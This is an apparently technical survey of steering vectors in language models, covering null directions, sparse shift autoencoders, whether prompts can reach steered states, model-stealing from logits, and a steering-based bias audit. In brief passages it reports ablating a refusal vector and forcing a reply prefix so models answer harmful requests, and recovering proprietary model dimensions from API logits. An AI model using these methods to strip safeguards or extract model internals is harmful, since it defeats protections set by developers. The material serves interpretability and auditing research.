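| Block's response | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Change at layer 11 | (3, −1, 3) | (4, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Change in the two logits | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |

The residual connection carries the difference between the two vectors forward, so they would look the same at layer 11 only if the block added exactly (−1, −1, 1) to cancel it. This can happen only if I + B is not invertible.

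The paper tests whether two vectors are equivalent by comparing only logits, although its "white-box single-layer" setting also lets the researcher read the activations at one layer. If that is layer 10, the two vectors produce different activations there.

Even after telling v and v′ apart, the experimenter needs to compare them with the model's unsteered activations to find out which one the model uses. Suppose polite and curt prompts naturally differ by (3, −1, 0) at layer 10 and (3, −1, 3) at layer 11. Then v matches at both layers and v′ at neither, so v better describes how the activations differ. But v contains a null component, (2/3, 2/3, −2/3), which has no effect on the logits. The match doesn't show that this component contributes to politeness, because the component may come from something else that polite prompts have in common.

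A mismatch is also hard to interpret. If the natural difference at layer 11 were (3, −1, 5), it would exceed v by (0, 0, 2). The block might have added the extra amount using information from other tokens, in which case the mismatch wouldn't be evidence against v.

Consistency between layers cannot rule out any vector by itself, because multiplying any layer 10 vector by I + B gives a consistent vector at layer 11. The formula in the paper's appendix minimises the total mismatch between layers, which is zero when every vector is zero. Consistency can rule out vectors only if each layer's vector comes from separate evidence, such as the natural differences between prompts at that layer.

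### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues prove that their sparse shift autoencoder can identify steering vectors under stated assumptions. They train it on differences between the activations of two texts, instead of on the activations themselves. For example, the two texts might describe spectacle frames that differ in colour and texture but have the same shape. Nobody needs to label which concepts changed.

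The autoencoder multiplies each difference by one matrix to estimate how much every concept changed, then multiplies these estimates by a second matrix to rebuild the difference. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while limiting the average number of concepts estimated to have changed. Each column of the second matrix is a candidate steering vector.

The main theorem assumes that:

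- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that change have linearly independent directions, so there can be at most d of them.
- For each concept, there are pairs of texts in which it stays the same, and every other concept changes in at least some of those pairs.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that concepts don't always change in fixed proportions.

If the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts, the autoencoder recovers their directions up to order and length. Without the limit, it recovers them only up to an invertible mixture.

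An example with two concepts shows how the limit eliminates mixtures. Let a be the direction for language and b the direction for gender. Suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in gender, and a third in both. The directions a and a + b can also reconstruct every difference, but they need more non-zero amounts:

| What changes | Using a and b | Using a and a + b |
|---|---|---|
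| Language only | 1 | 1 |
| Gender only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The second set needs two amounts for a change in gender because b = (a + b) − a, so a limit of 1.33 excludes that set.

The example also shows why the theorem needs its last two assumptions. If gender never changed without language, the second row would disappear and both averages would be 1.5. If language and gender always changed by equal amounts when they changed together, a + b alone would reconstruct those pairs, and both averages would be 1.33.

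Unlike ICA, this method allows correlated concepts, as long as they sometimes change separately. Its assumption of linearity is more demanding. Joshi and colleagues mainly used the last layer, where they consider linearity best supported by theory. No later blocks transform the vector, so success there doesn't show how well the method would steer from a middle layer.

They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Their main measure, the mean correlation coefficient, finds the learned dimension that best tracks each concept and averages the correlations. A perfect score is 1. These are some of the results for Gemma:

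| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing sparse autoencoder | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest gain over the existing autoencoder is on correlated concepts, as expected from the theory. The gains on the last three datasets are smaller, and the gain for refusal is well within the reported variation. The refusal score of 0.62 is also far from perfect recovery. These scores measure agreement with labels, so they aren't direct evidence that no other direction would score as well.

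Joshi and colleagues also compared each steering vector with the difference between texts that differ in one concept. Methods with higher correlation scores generally produced vectors that matched this difference more closely. A vector learned from English-to-French translations of occupation words also transferred to words for household objects, where ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

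Better steering is not always evidence of better identification. When the autoencoder had more dimensions than there were concepts, steering became more accurate even though the correlation score fell substantially. In the experiments on language models, the autoencoder had as many dimensions as the activation, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Separate features with shared effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that track one concept also steer only that concept. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could vary how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including the sparse shift version,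 on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The features looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most features predicted only one concept, though a classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. The sparse shift autoencoder's correlation score stayed steady even when two values always occurred together. Mueller and colleagues say this follows from the autoencoder's theory, but the theorem excludes concepts that always change together, so something else must explain the steady score.

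For the steering test, they took the feature that best tracked each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes at the final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. They then calculated

selectivity = size of the change in the target / total size of the changes in other concepts

A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The total covers seven to nine other values, so the average unintended change would be about half the size of the intended one. The table shows the average over features, with the best feature in brackets. Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features, while in ReLU autoencoders the number of active features can vary.

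| Autoencoder | Correlation between two values in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The intended change exceeded the total unintended change in only two of the 12 settings, and in those two only for the best feature. The sparse shift autoencoder has an identification theorem, but its average selectivity was lower than the Top-K autoencoder's in all four comparisons. Concepts also responded to other concepts' features. The ratio of a concept's response to its own feature to its total response to other concepts' features averaged between 0.23 and 0.76.

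Interactions between features don't explain these side effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects (R² of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction). Effects can add up perfectly even when each feature affects several concepts. For example, if a sentiment feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 4 and of science by 2, and a science feature raises them by 1 and 3, their effects add up perfectly when steering both raises each by 5.

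The size of the problem in ordinary steering is less certain. Setting a feature to five times its natural maximum is a strong intervention, and weaker ones might have proportionally smaller side effects. In addition, probes at the final layer measure changes in activations, which may not all appear in the generated text.

Later blocks could produce such side effects by turning a change along a sentiment feature into changes in domain or tense. The proof for sparse shift autoencoders covers only how concepts relate to activations, so it doesn't limit these side effects.

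## Whether any prompt can produce a steered internal state

Even if a steering vector exactly matches the direction a model uses for politeness, adding it can put the model into a state it never enters without steering. Polite prompts change activations in many ways at once and by different amounts at different tokens, while steering usually adds the same vector at every token. If no prompt can produce the steered state, the steered model's behavior may be poor evidence of how the unsteered model works.

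*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely moves an activation to a point that no prompt reaches. The paper treats a model as a function from prompts to activations, which would be surjective if every possible activation came from some prompt. The proofs concern exact equality, but the value of a steering experiment depends more on how close the nearest reachable state is and whether it leads to the same text.

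### Different prompts give different activations

The theorems build on injectivity. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last tokens. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial weights. The proof has four steps:

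1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the weights.
2. Show that this function is real-analytic, which means that near every point a Taylor series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms) reproduces it exactly.
3. Use a known fact about real-analytic functions. Each is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random point misses it with probability one, as a random dart misses a line drawn on a sheet of paper.
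4. Find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If their last tokens differ, for instance, switching off every layer leaves two different starting vectors. The function is therefore not zero everywhere.

A model's context window limits the length of its prompts, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the probability that any pair produces the same internal state is still zero. Training by gradient descent preserves this, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but doesn't shrink it to zero volume. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

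Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in trained models, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last layer.

Injectivity makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. The SipIt algorithm does this using the activation at every token position of one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. It still finds the right token when the observed activations are noisy, if the error is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

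### Why steering misses the reachable points

The activations that prompts produce are finitely many points in a continuous space. If d were 2, they would be dots on a page, and moving one by a random amount would almost surely put it on blank paper. Mishra and colleagues prove this formally for random steering vectors in their first theorem, using the same kind of proof as the injectivity result.

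For steering at a single layer, a shorter argument gives the same conclusion without injectivity. The layers below are unaffected, so the steered activation is h + αv. It equals another prompt's activation h′ only if

v = (h′ − h)/α

There are finitely many such differences, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution misses all of them with probability one.

Experimenters compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random. With a single prompt on each side, the steered activation can exactly match one that a prompt produces. For example, if v is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", then adding v to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love". The second theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts in each set. It shows that steering with the difference between the two sets' mean activations,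 like steering with a random vector, almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce.

Constructing weights for which no match occurs requires assumptions about the contrasting prompts. Their lengths must vary, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues claim that all practical sets meet these conditions, but chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing markers, which violates the second. The theorem probably still holds, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel out of the difference, but the published proof doesn't cover this case.

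The third theorem deals with vectors that someone designs to produce a match. Suppose an experimenter wants to turn one prompt's activations into another's:

| Position | Activation before steering | Target activation | Vector needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Second | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |

Adding (3, −1) gives a match at the first position, but at the second it gives (6, −1) instead of (2, 2). By the theorem, such a match almost surely breaks at the next token. The result depends on adding the same vector at every position. An experimenter who could choose a new vector for each token could copy the other prompt's activations at every position.

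### Trying to recover a prompt from steered activations

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They kept the models small because the search tries every token in the vocabulary. They either subtracted a refusal vector, so that the model answered harmful requests, or added a vector for an "evil" persona, and they used ten prompts for each vector.

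SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt tested. Nothing comes before the first token, so without steering the model can produce only one activation there for each token in the vocabulary, and SipIt tried them all. Therefore, no prompt can match the steered activations position by position from the start. This does not rule out a longer prompt that begins with an instruction and matches them only from the question onward.

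Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. In most cases, these tokens formed the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model gave its usual answer to that prompt. They interpreted this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that another prompt can't reproduce.

Geometry offers a less dramatic explanation. Suppose the original token gives the activation (0, 0), another token gives (3, 0), and the steering vector is (0, 1):

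| Strength | Distance from steered state to original token | Distance to other token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 100.04 |

The original token stays nearest at every steering strength because v is orthogonal to the difference between the tokens. A vector for a general trait should be roughly orthogonal to most differences between individual words, since averaging over many prompts removes what is specific to each. The nearest-token test also changes only one token at a time and holds the recovered tokens before it fixed, so it leaves out the states that a different earlier context would produce. Prompts normally bring out a persona through that earlier context.

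In a further experiment, Mishra and colleagues did change the context, putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. They compared the activations over the request and the steered answer in two runs, one steered without examples and one unsteered with them. In the Llama model, the activations were closest with no examples and moved further apart as the number of examples grew, even though 32 or 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly, if at all, and the refusal rates followed different patterns.

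They conclude that the examples and the steering vector stop refusals by different means. But a long prefix changes activations for many reasons, and total distance can't separate the change that affects refusal from the rest. Suppose the original activation is (0, 0), steering moves it to (4, 0), and the examples move it to (4, 10). The examples match steering exactly in the first coordinate, yet the distance from the steered state has risen from 4 to 10. A better comparison would measure the change along the refusal vector and include equally long prefixes of harmless examples as a control.

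The measure of behaviour is also rough, because it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one published sample with 64 examples, the model doesn't refuse a request for a hacking program, but instead describes a social media program that promotes a secure network.

Mishra and colleagues also tried an automatic prompt optimiser. It produced instructions that quoted part of the steered answer, but the model still refused. Nor could they reproduce the steered text by training prefixes of "soft tokens", vectors that need not correspond to any real token. The theorems don't cover soft tokens, which can vary continuously, so the soft-token failure may reflect the difficulty of the search more than a limit on which states are reachable.

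### Exact equality and closeness

The theorems apply at any nonzero steering strength α, so an experimenter can't use them to tell a negligible change from a drastic one. For example, adding a steering vector at α = 0.000001 almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces, but this activation is so close to the original prompt's that the model will nearly always write the same text.

Counting the possible prompts doesn't show how close their activations can come to a steered state. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, because there are only countably many fractions, yet there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes. Prompts of limited length do leave gaps between the activations they produce, but the theorems give no lower limit on the distance from a steered state to the nearest of those activations. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance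 to future work.

The argument from probability also assumes infinitely precise numbers. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so with 16 bits per entry there are 2^65,536 possible activations. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share exactly the same activation at the last token in any given layer. The "probability zero" of the theorems is therefore not literally true of a model running on a computer, though this doesn't mean that any particular steered state is reachable. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. In their experiments, a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave the same overall result as the original.

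### Unreachable states and reachable behaviour

Different activations can lead to the same text, so showing that no prompt can produce a state doesn't show that no prompt can produce the behaviour. In their abstract, Mishra and colleagues claim that no prompt can reproduce the same "internal behavior", which fits the theorems. In the caption of the opening figure, they go further and claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". They later accept that a prompt might get past a model's safeguards as successfully as steering does without producing similar activations.

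GPT-2 gives an exact counterexample to the caption. As the discussion of null directions showed, adding the same number to every entry of an activation leaves all the logits unchanged. Prompts can produce only finitely many of these shifted activations, so nearly all of them are unreachable, yet the steered model behaves exactly as it does on the original prompt without steering.

"The same behaviour" also needs a looser definition than identical probabilities. Experimenters usually mean that the model writes the same text, makes the same decision or gets a similar score for a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity result from activations to next-token probabilities, with the same caveats about finite precision, so two different prompts almost surely give at least slightly different probabilities. If the probabilities had to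 be identical, even "Please help me" and "Could you help me?" would not count as producing the same behaviour.

By these looser standards, prompts can sometimes match steering. Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer in the prompt and instructed the Llama model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, although its activations still differed from the steered ones. Copying is a trivial way to reproduce text, but the result shows that the same words can come from different internal states.

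Forcing Llama-3.2-1B to begin its replies with "Here" also raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase, from 16% to 96% on 572 harmful requests, compared with 98% under steering. The 96% figure may be too high, because the forced first word replaces the usual opening of a refusal. One model with extra safety training resisted this method but not steering, so steering doesn't always have an easy substitute.

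Mishra and colleagues are right that successful steering doesn't prove that a prompt could do the same, but their theorems aren't evidence that a prompt couldn't. Perhaps no prompt can produce Turner and colleagues' eloquent mathematics, but showing this would require searching over prompts and measuring eloquence, not equality of activations.

### Prompting and steering as changes in the same odds

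Other researchers emphasise how similar prompting and steering are. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) describes both as ways of changing a model's belief in a concept, such as whether it is playing a narcissist. In its Bayesian account, steering changes the model's prior odds for the concept, and examples in the prompt are evidence that raises the odds.

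On a logarithmic scale these effects add up:

log-odds of the concept = b + aα + gNᵏ

Here b is the starting point, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants a and g set how much steering and examples matter. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. With invented values of b = −4, a = 2, g = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the model reaches even odds at these points:

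| Steering strength | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| −1 | 144 |
| 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 |

The formula predicts that the probability of an answer that fits the concept follows an S-shaped curve as Nᵏ grows, and another as α grows. It also predicts that the two effects combine simply enough to calculate how many examples will switch the model to such answers at a given steering strength.

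Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They used difference-of-means vectors and up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants a, b, g and k to average answer probabilities, leaving out some steering strengths each time. Predictions for the omitted strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with observed ones.

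This is strong evidence that, within the tested range, steering adds roughly the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains. It is weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference, because any process in which steering adds a constant amount would give the same formula. Describing the effect of steering in terms of a "prior" is therefore an interpretation. Bigelow and colleagues also note that the formula fits averages better than individual answers.

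The main tests limit steering strength to between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, because the effect stops rising steadily at larger values. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes activations out of the region where their account applies. If so, an unnatural state would be visibly affecting behaviour. Exact unreachability can't predict that effect, because it is the same at every strength.

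Another of their results suggests that examples in a prompt don't simply push activations along the steering vector. They computed vectors from prompts containing several examples, which should express the persona more clearly than single questions do. When they scaled all vectors to the same length, those from several examples steered less strongly than those from single questions. They have no explanation for this.

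### Steering that imitates a prompt

Bigelow and colleagues compare answer probabilities, which don't show how similar the internal states are. *Steer Like the LLM* measures that similarity directly. It runs the model twice on the same text, once with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in the prompt and once without. The difference between the two activations at each token is the shift the instruction caused. The shifts tend to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic, and small at many other tokens.

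To imitate these shifts, the paper's method gives each steered layer one direction and a gate like those of Gurgurov and colleagues, except that the strength it sets for each token can't fall below 0. Training adjusts the gate and the direction to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The measure of success is

relative error = length of (prompt's shift − steering's shift) / length of prompt's shift

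A relative error of 0 means the two shifts are identical, and a relative error of 1 means steering is no closer to the prompted state than doing nothing. Suppose constant steering adds (3, 0) at every token. The relative error is 0.4 where the prompt causes a shift of (5, 0), but 5 where the prompt causes a shift of only (0.5, 0). Constant steering can therefore point in the right direction and still be worse than no steering at tokens the prompt barely affects.

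For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the relative error of single-layer steering rose above 1 at the steered layer, then fell below 1 as later layers partly corrected the mismatch. The method did much better when it steered at all layers. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than activations from paraphrased instructions were.

It also affected behaviour about as strongly as prompting. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits, with the strength of each method set so that its text is as coherent as the prompted text:

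| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to match prompted activations, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to match prompted activations, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Imitation didn't work for several instructions about answer format. Training barely reduced the mismatch, which suggests that one direction per layer is too simple to reproduce what those prompts do. Even when imitation succeeds, the vectors may not show how the prompt works. Two all-layer methods came close to the same prompted activations using vectors with low cosine similarity to each other.

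### How far the accounts conflict

The three papers measure similarity differently. Mishra and colleagues ask whether two activations are identical in every entry, *Steer Like the LLM* measures the distance between them, and Bigelow and colleagues compare the odds of one answer over another. These measurements are compatible because a steered activation can differ from every activation that a prompt can produce, yet lie close to one of them and give the same odds.

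The interpretations are harder to reconcile, since Bigelow and colleagues describe a common mechanism behind prompting and steering, while Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two are not mechanistically equivalent. Neither conclusion follows from the data, because prompting and steering can produce the same odds through different computations, and even if they produce different activations, those can feed into the same later computation.

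*Steer Like the LLM* also partly answers how close a prompt can come to a steered state, because it measures the distance between steered and prompted states. With the all-layer method, the steered state is closer to the prompted state than the state from an ordinary rewording is. With a constant vector at one layer, the steered state is further from the prompted state than the unsteered state is, at least at the layer of the injection. Mishra and colleagues measured at exactly that layer, where the mismatch is probably largest. Some other prompt might come closer in either case, since *Steer Like the LLM* compares steering with chosen instructions and doesn't search for the nearest prompt.

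The formula of Bigelow and colleagues suggests a more direct experiment. In the invented example above, 64 examples without steering give the same odds as 16 examples with steering at strength 1. An experimenter could find such pairs in a real model and compare their activations at every layer, using the differences between reworded prompts with the same odds as a baseline. If the paired activations differed at the injection layer but converged later, prompting and steering would probably be feeding into a shared computation. If they stayed further apart than those of the reworded prompts through the last layers, in directions that affect the output, prompting and steering would more likely be producing the same odds through separate computations.

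## What can be learned with and without access to activations

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can find out which wordings make it more polite. Finding the direction that steers it towards politeness takes more access. The table starts with the least access, and each row assumes the access in the rows above it:

| Access | What it can show about a steering direction | What it leaves open |
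|---|---|---|
| Text | How prompts change the behaviour | The direction itself |
| Token probabilities | Changes too small to notice in sampled text | The direction itself |
| Full logits | The model's width and the geometry of its last layer | The layers below |
| A steering control run by the provider | How the behaviour changes with α | Which vector the provider adds, and where |
| Activations at one layer | The difference of means there and its angle to other directions | What later blocks do with it |
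| Activations at every layer | How a shift grows, shrinks or turns on its way to the output | How each block computes its response |
| Weights | The Jacobian, and the result of any experiment on the model | How to interpret the results |

### Why text does not reveal a direction

The numbers in an activation depend on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the output. Take any rotation Q, and let Qᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Now build a second model in which everything that writes to the residual stream rotates its output by Q, so that each activation h becomes Qh. Everything that reads from the stream first applies Qᵀ. If W is a matrix with which a block reads the stream, and U is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, then

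(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

(UQᵀ)(Qh) = Uh

Every block works with the same values as before (first line), and the logits are the same on every prompt (second line). The direction v in the original model is Qv in the second model, and no amount of text, token probabilities or logits can show which model is running.

The two-token model used earlier shows how different v and Qv can look. Here Q turns the first two entries by 90 degrees:

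| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (3, −1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| Row of J for "thanks" | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Row of J for "whatever" | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Change in the two logits | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The two steering vectors are orthogonal as lists of numbers, yet each does the same job in its own model.

Real models also normalise their activations, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the argument still holds. A rotation doesn't change an activation's length, so dividing by the length works the same way before and after it. Many models also multiply each normalised entry by its own learned factor, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that, before rotating, one has to merge these factors into the matrices that read the stream. If the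 normalisation also subtracts the average entry, as in GPT-2, Q must keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed or reverse it, which still leaves an enormous choice of rotations. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses the same freedom to compress models.

The coordinates are arbitrary even for someone who can see them, so not knowing them matters less than it may seem. Lengths and angles are more meaningful, and rotation preserves them. If the politeness and formality directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 in one model, they have the same similarity in a rotated copy. But text doesn't reveal these angles either, since it shows only the result of the whole computation, and very different computations can give the same result. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives the example of adding to an MLP two neurons that always have the same activation but write opposite vectors. Their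 contributions cancel on every prompt, so they change the model's internal structure without changing its behaviour.

### What probabilities and logits add

Token probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries needed for a measurement. If a change in the prompt raises the probability of "thanks" from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, detecting this reliably from text alone would take roughly 100,000 answers to each version of the prompt. With access to the probabilities, it takes one query for each version.

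Full logits also reveal the model's width, d, because the model computes all of them from the d entries of its final activation. If d = 2 and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in U, the third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt. In a real model, the logits of 100,000 tokens may depend on only 4,096 numbers. After about d prompts, every new set of logits is a linear combination of earlier ones, so an observer can find the width by counting the prompts needed to reach that point.

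Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this approach in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096. They also show that token probabilities obey the same restriction as logits, so an interface that exposes enough probabilities also reveals the width. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two smaller OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $20, they also recovered all of U for both models, up to a change of coordinates. On GPT-2 Small, their method returned a width of 757 instead of 768, which they attribute to the model in effect using only 757 dimensions. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder.

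A model's full logits determine one kind of steering vector, up to a linear change of coordinates. The logits are the unembedding matrix U times the final normalised activation. Subtracting the average logits on curt prompts from the average logits on polite prompts therefore gives U times the difference between the mean activations at that point. This keeps all the information in the difference as long as U maps different activations to different logits.

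This doesn't help with the middle layers, where experimenters usually steer. Khilar built a toy model with activations of 64 entries and found that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix of its MLP could change without affecting any output. The inputs to that MLP varied in only 8 dimensions by design, so the proportion is weak evidence about real models, but the example shows that much of a single layer can be impossible to infer from outputs.

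### From a steering control to the weights

A provider could offer customers a politeness slider without showing them any activations. Customers could then measure how the odds of "thanks" change with α and find the range in which the text stays fluent. In the two-token model, they would learn that each unit of α adds 4 to the log-odds of "thanks" over "whatever". They wouldn't learn v, because other vectors have the same effect. They also couldn't be sure the provider was adding a vector, since a hidden instruction or a bonus for polite tokens might produce a similar curve. To judge whether the effect was specific to the politeness vector, they would need a second slider that adds random vectors of the same length.

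With access to activations at one layer, experimenters can compute v and check whether polite prompts naturally shift the activations in that direction. If they can read activations but not change them, they can train a probe but can't test whether the model uses what the probe detects. Permission to change activations also lets them steer the model, but the resulting logits don't determine all of v, as the null-space argument showed.

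With access to every layer, researchers can follow a shift from block to block and restore a component at each layer in turn to see which layers carry it. If they also have the weights, they can compute exact Jacobians and gradients and retrain the model.

An outsider can get nearly all of this without a copy of the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its parameters.

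### An audit that steers instead of editing the input

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering finds bias that prompts miss. They gave models with 7 or 8 billion parameters four kinds of decision:

- **Judicial.** The model convicts or acquits a defendant, or chooses between life imprisonment and the death penalty. Its only evidence is a transcript of something the defendant said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English.
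- **Credit.** It classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks from 1,000 financial profiles.
- **Admissions.** It accepts or rejects university applicants, given their grades, activities, recommendation letters and first names.
- **Medical.** It answers multiple-choice exam questions about patients.

The prompt-side test edits the input, for example by describing the same credit applicant as female and then as male. The bias score is the difference between the average outcomes for the two descriptions. The steering test leaves the applicant's gender out of the prompt. It moves the activation at one layer to a neutral point along a gender vector, then adds the vector at strengths from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Its bias score is the slope of the outcome against the strength.

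On admissions and medical questions, both tests found little bias in most models, so steering doesn't produce large scores everywhere. The results for credit differ more. The scores below are in percentage points, and a negative score means the model is less likely to call women bad risks. Fin-Llama3 is Llama 3 with extra training on financial text.

| Model | Steering (two vectors from different data) | Gender stated in the prompt | Most strongly gendered names | Slightly wider set of names |
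|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11, −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36, −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17, −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66, −2.15 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Stating the gender in the prompt revealed almost no bias in Llama, while steering revealed about 5 points. To check whether this bias was real, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the profiles in the prompts instead of stating a gender. The most strongly gendered names gave a score of −4.26. This is good evidence that steering had found a bias that affects ordinary inputs. It also means that better prompts could have revealed the bias without any access to activations.

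### Whether the bias would appear in use

It is harder to say how large the bias would be in practice. In Llama, adding slightly less gendered names moved the score from −4.26 to −1.26, so the steering score resembles the most extreme case. Names also carry information about age and background, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets.

The scores are also on different scales. The score for stating the gender measures the full change from male to female, while the slope measures the effect of one unit of steering strength, which is half the steering range. For Llama, steering from one end of the range to the other would change the outcome by about 10 points.

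We don't know how far real applications move the activation along the gender vector. If, for example, typical masculine and feminine names put an application at −0.2 and 0.2, a slope of −5.11 would predict a difference of 5.11 × 0.4 ≈ 2 points. Cyberey and colleagues measured where names fall along the vector and found that the positions had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of women among people with each name. But they used a prompt that asks for the gender of the name, and the shift in a loan application could be much smaller.

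In the judicial task, experiments with prompts haven't confirmed the steering result. These scores are for conviction, and a positive score means the model convicts Black defendants more often. Saul-7B is a model trained on legal text.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, vector from dialects | Steering, vector from racial identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
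| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues take the agreement between the two steering vectors as a sign that steering is the more reliable test. But the vectors have cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.84, so they should give similar results whether or not they measure racial bias correctly. The disagreement between the prompt-side tests may also be real. Safety training may have taught these models to be lenient when a prompt mentions race, with no effect when only the dialect suggests it. A score of 19.66 for Saul is a reason to look for inputs that produce such a bias, but changing the dialect produced only 2.91 and stating the race reversed the sign.

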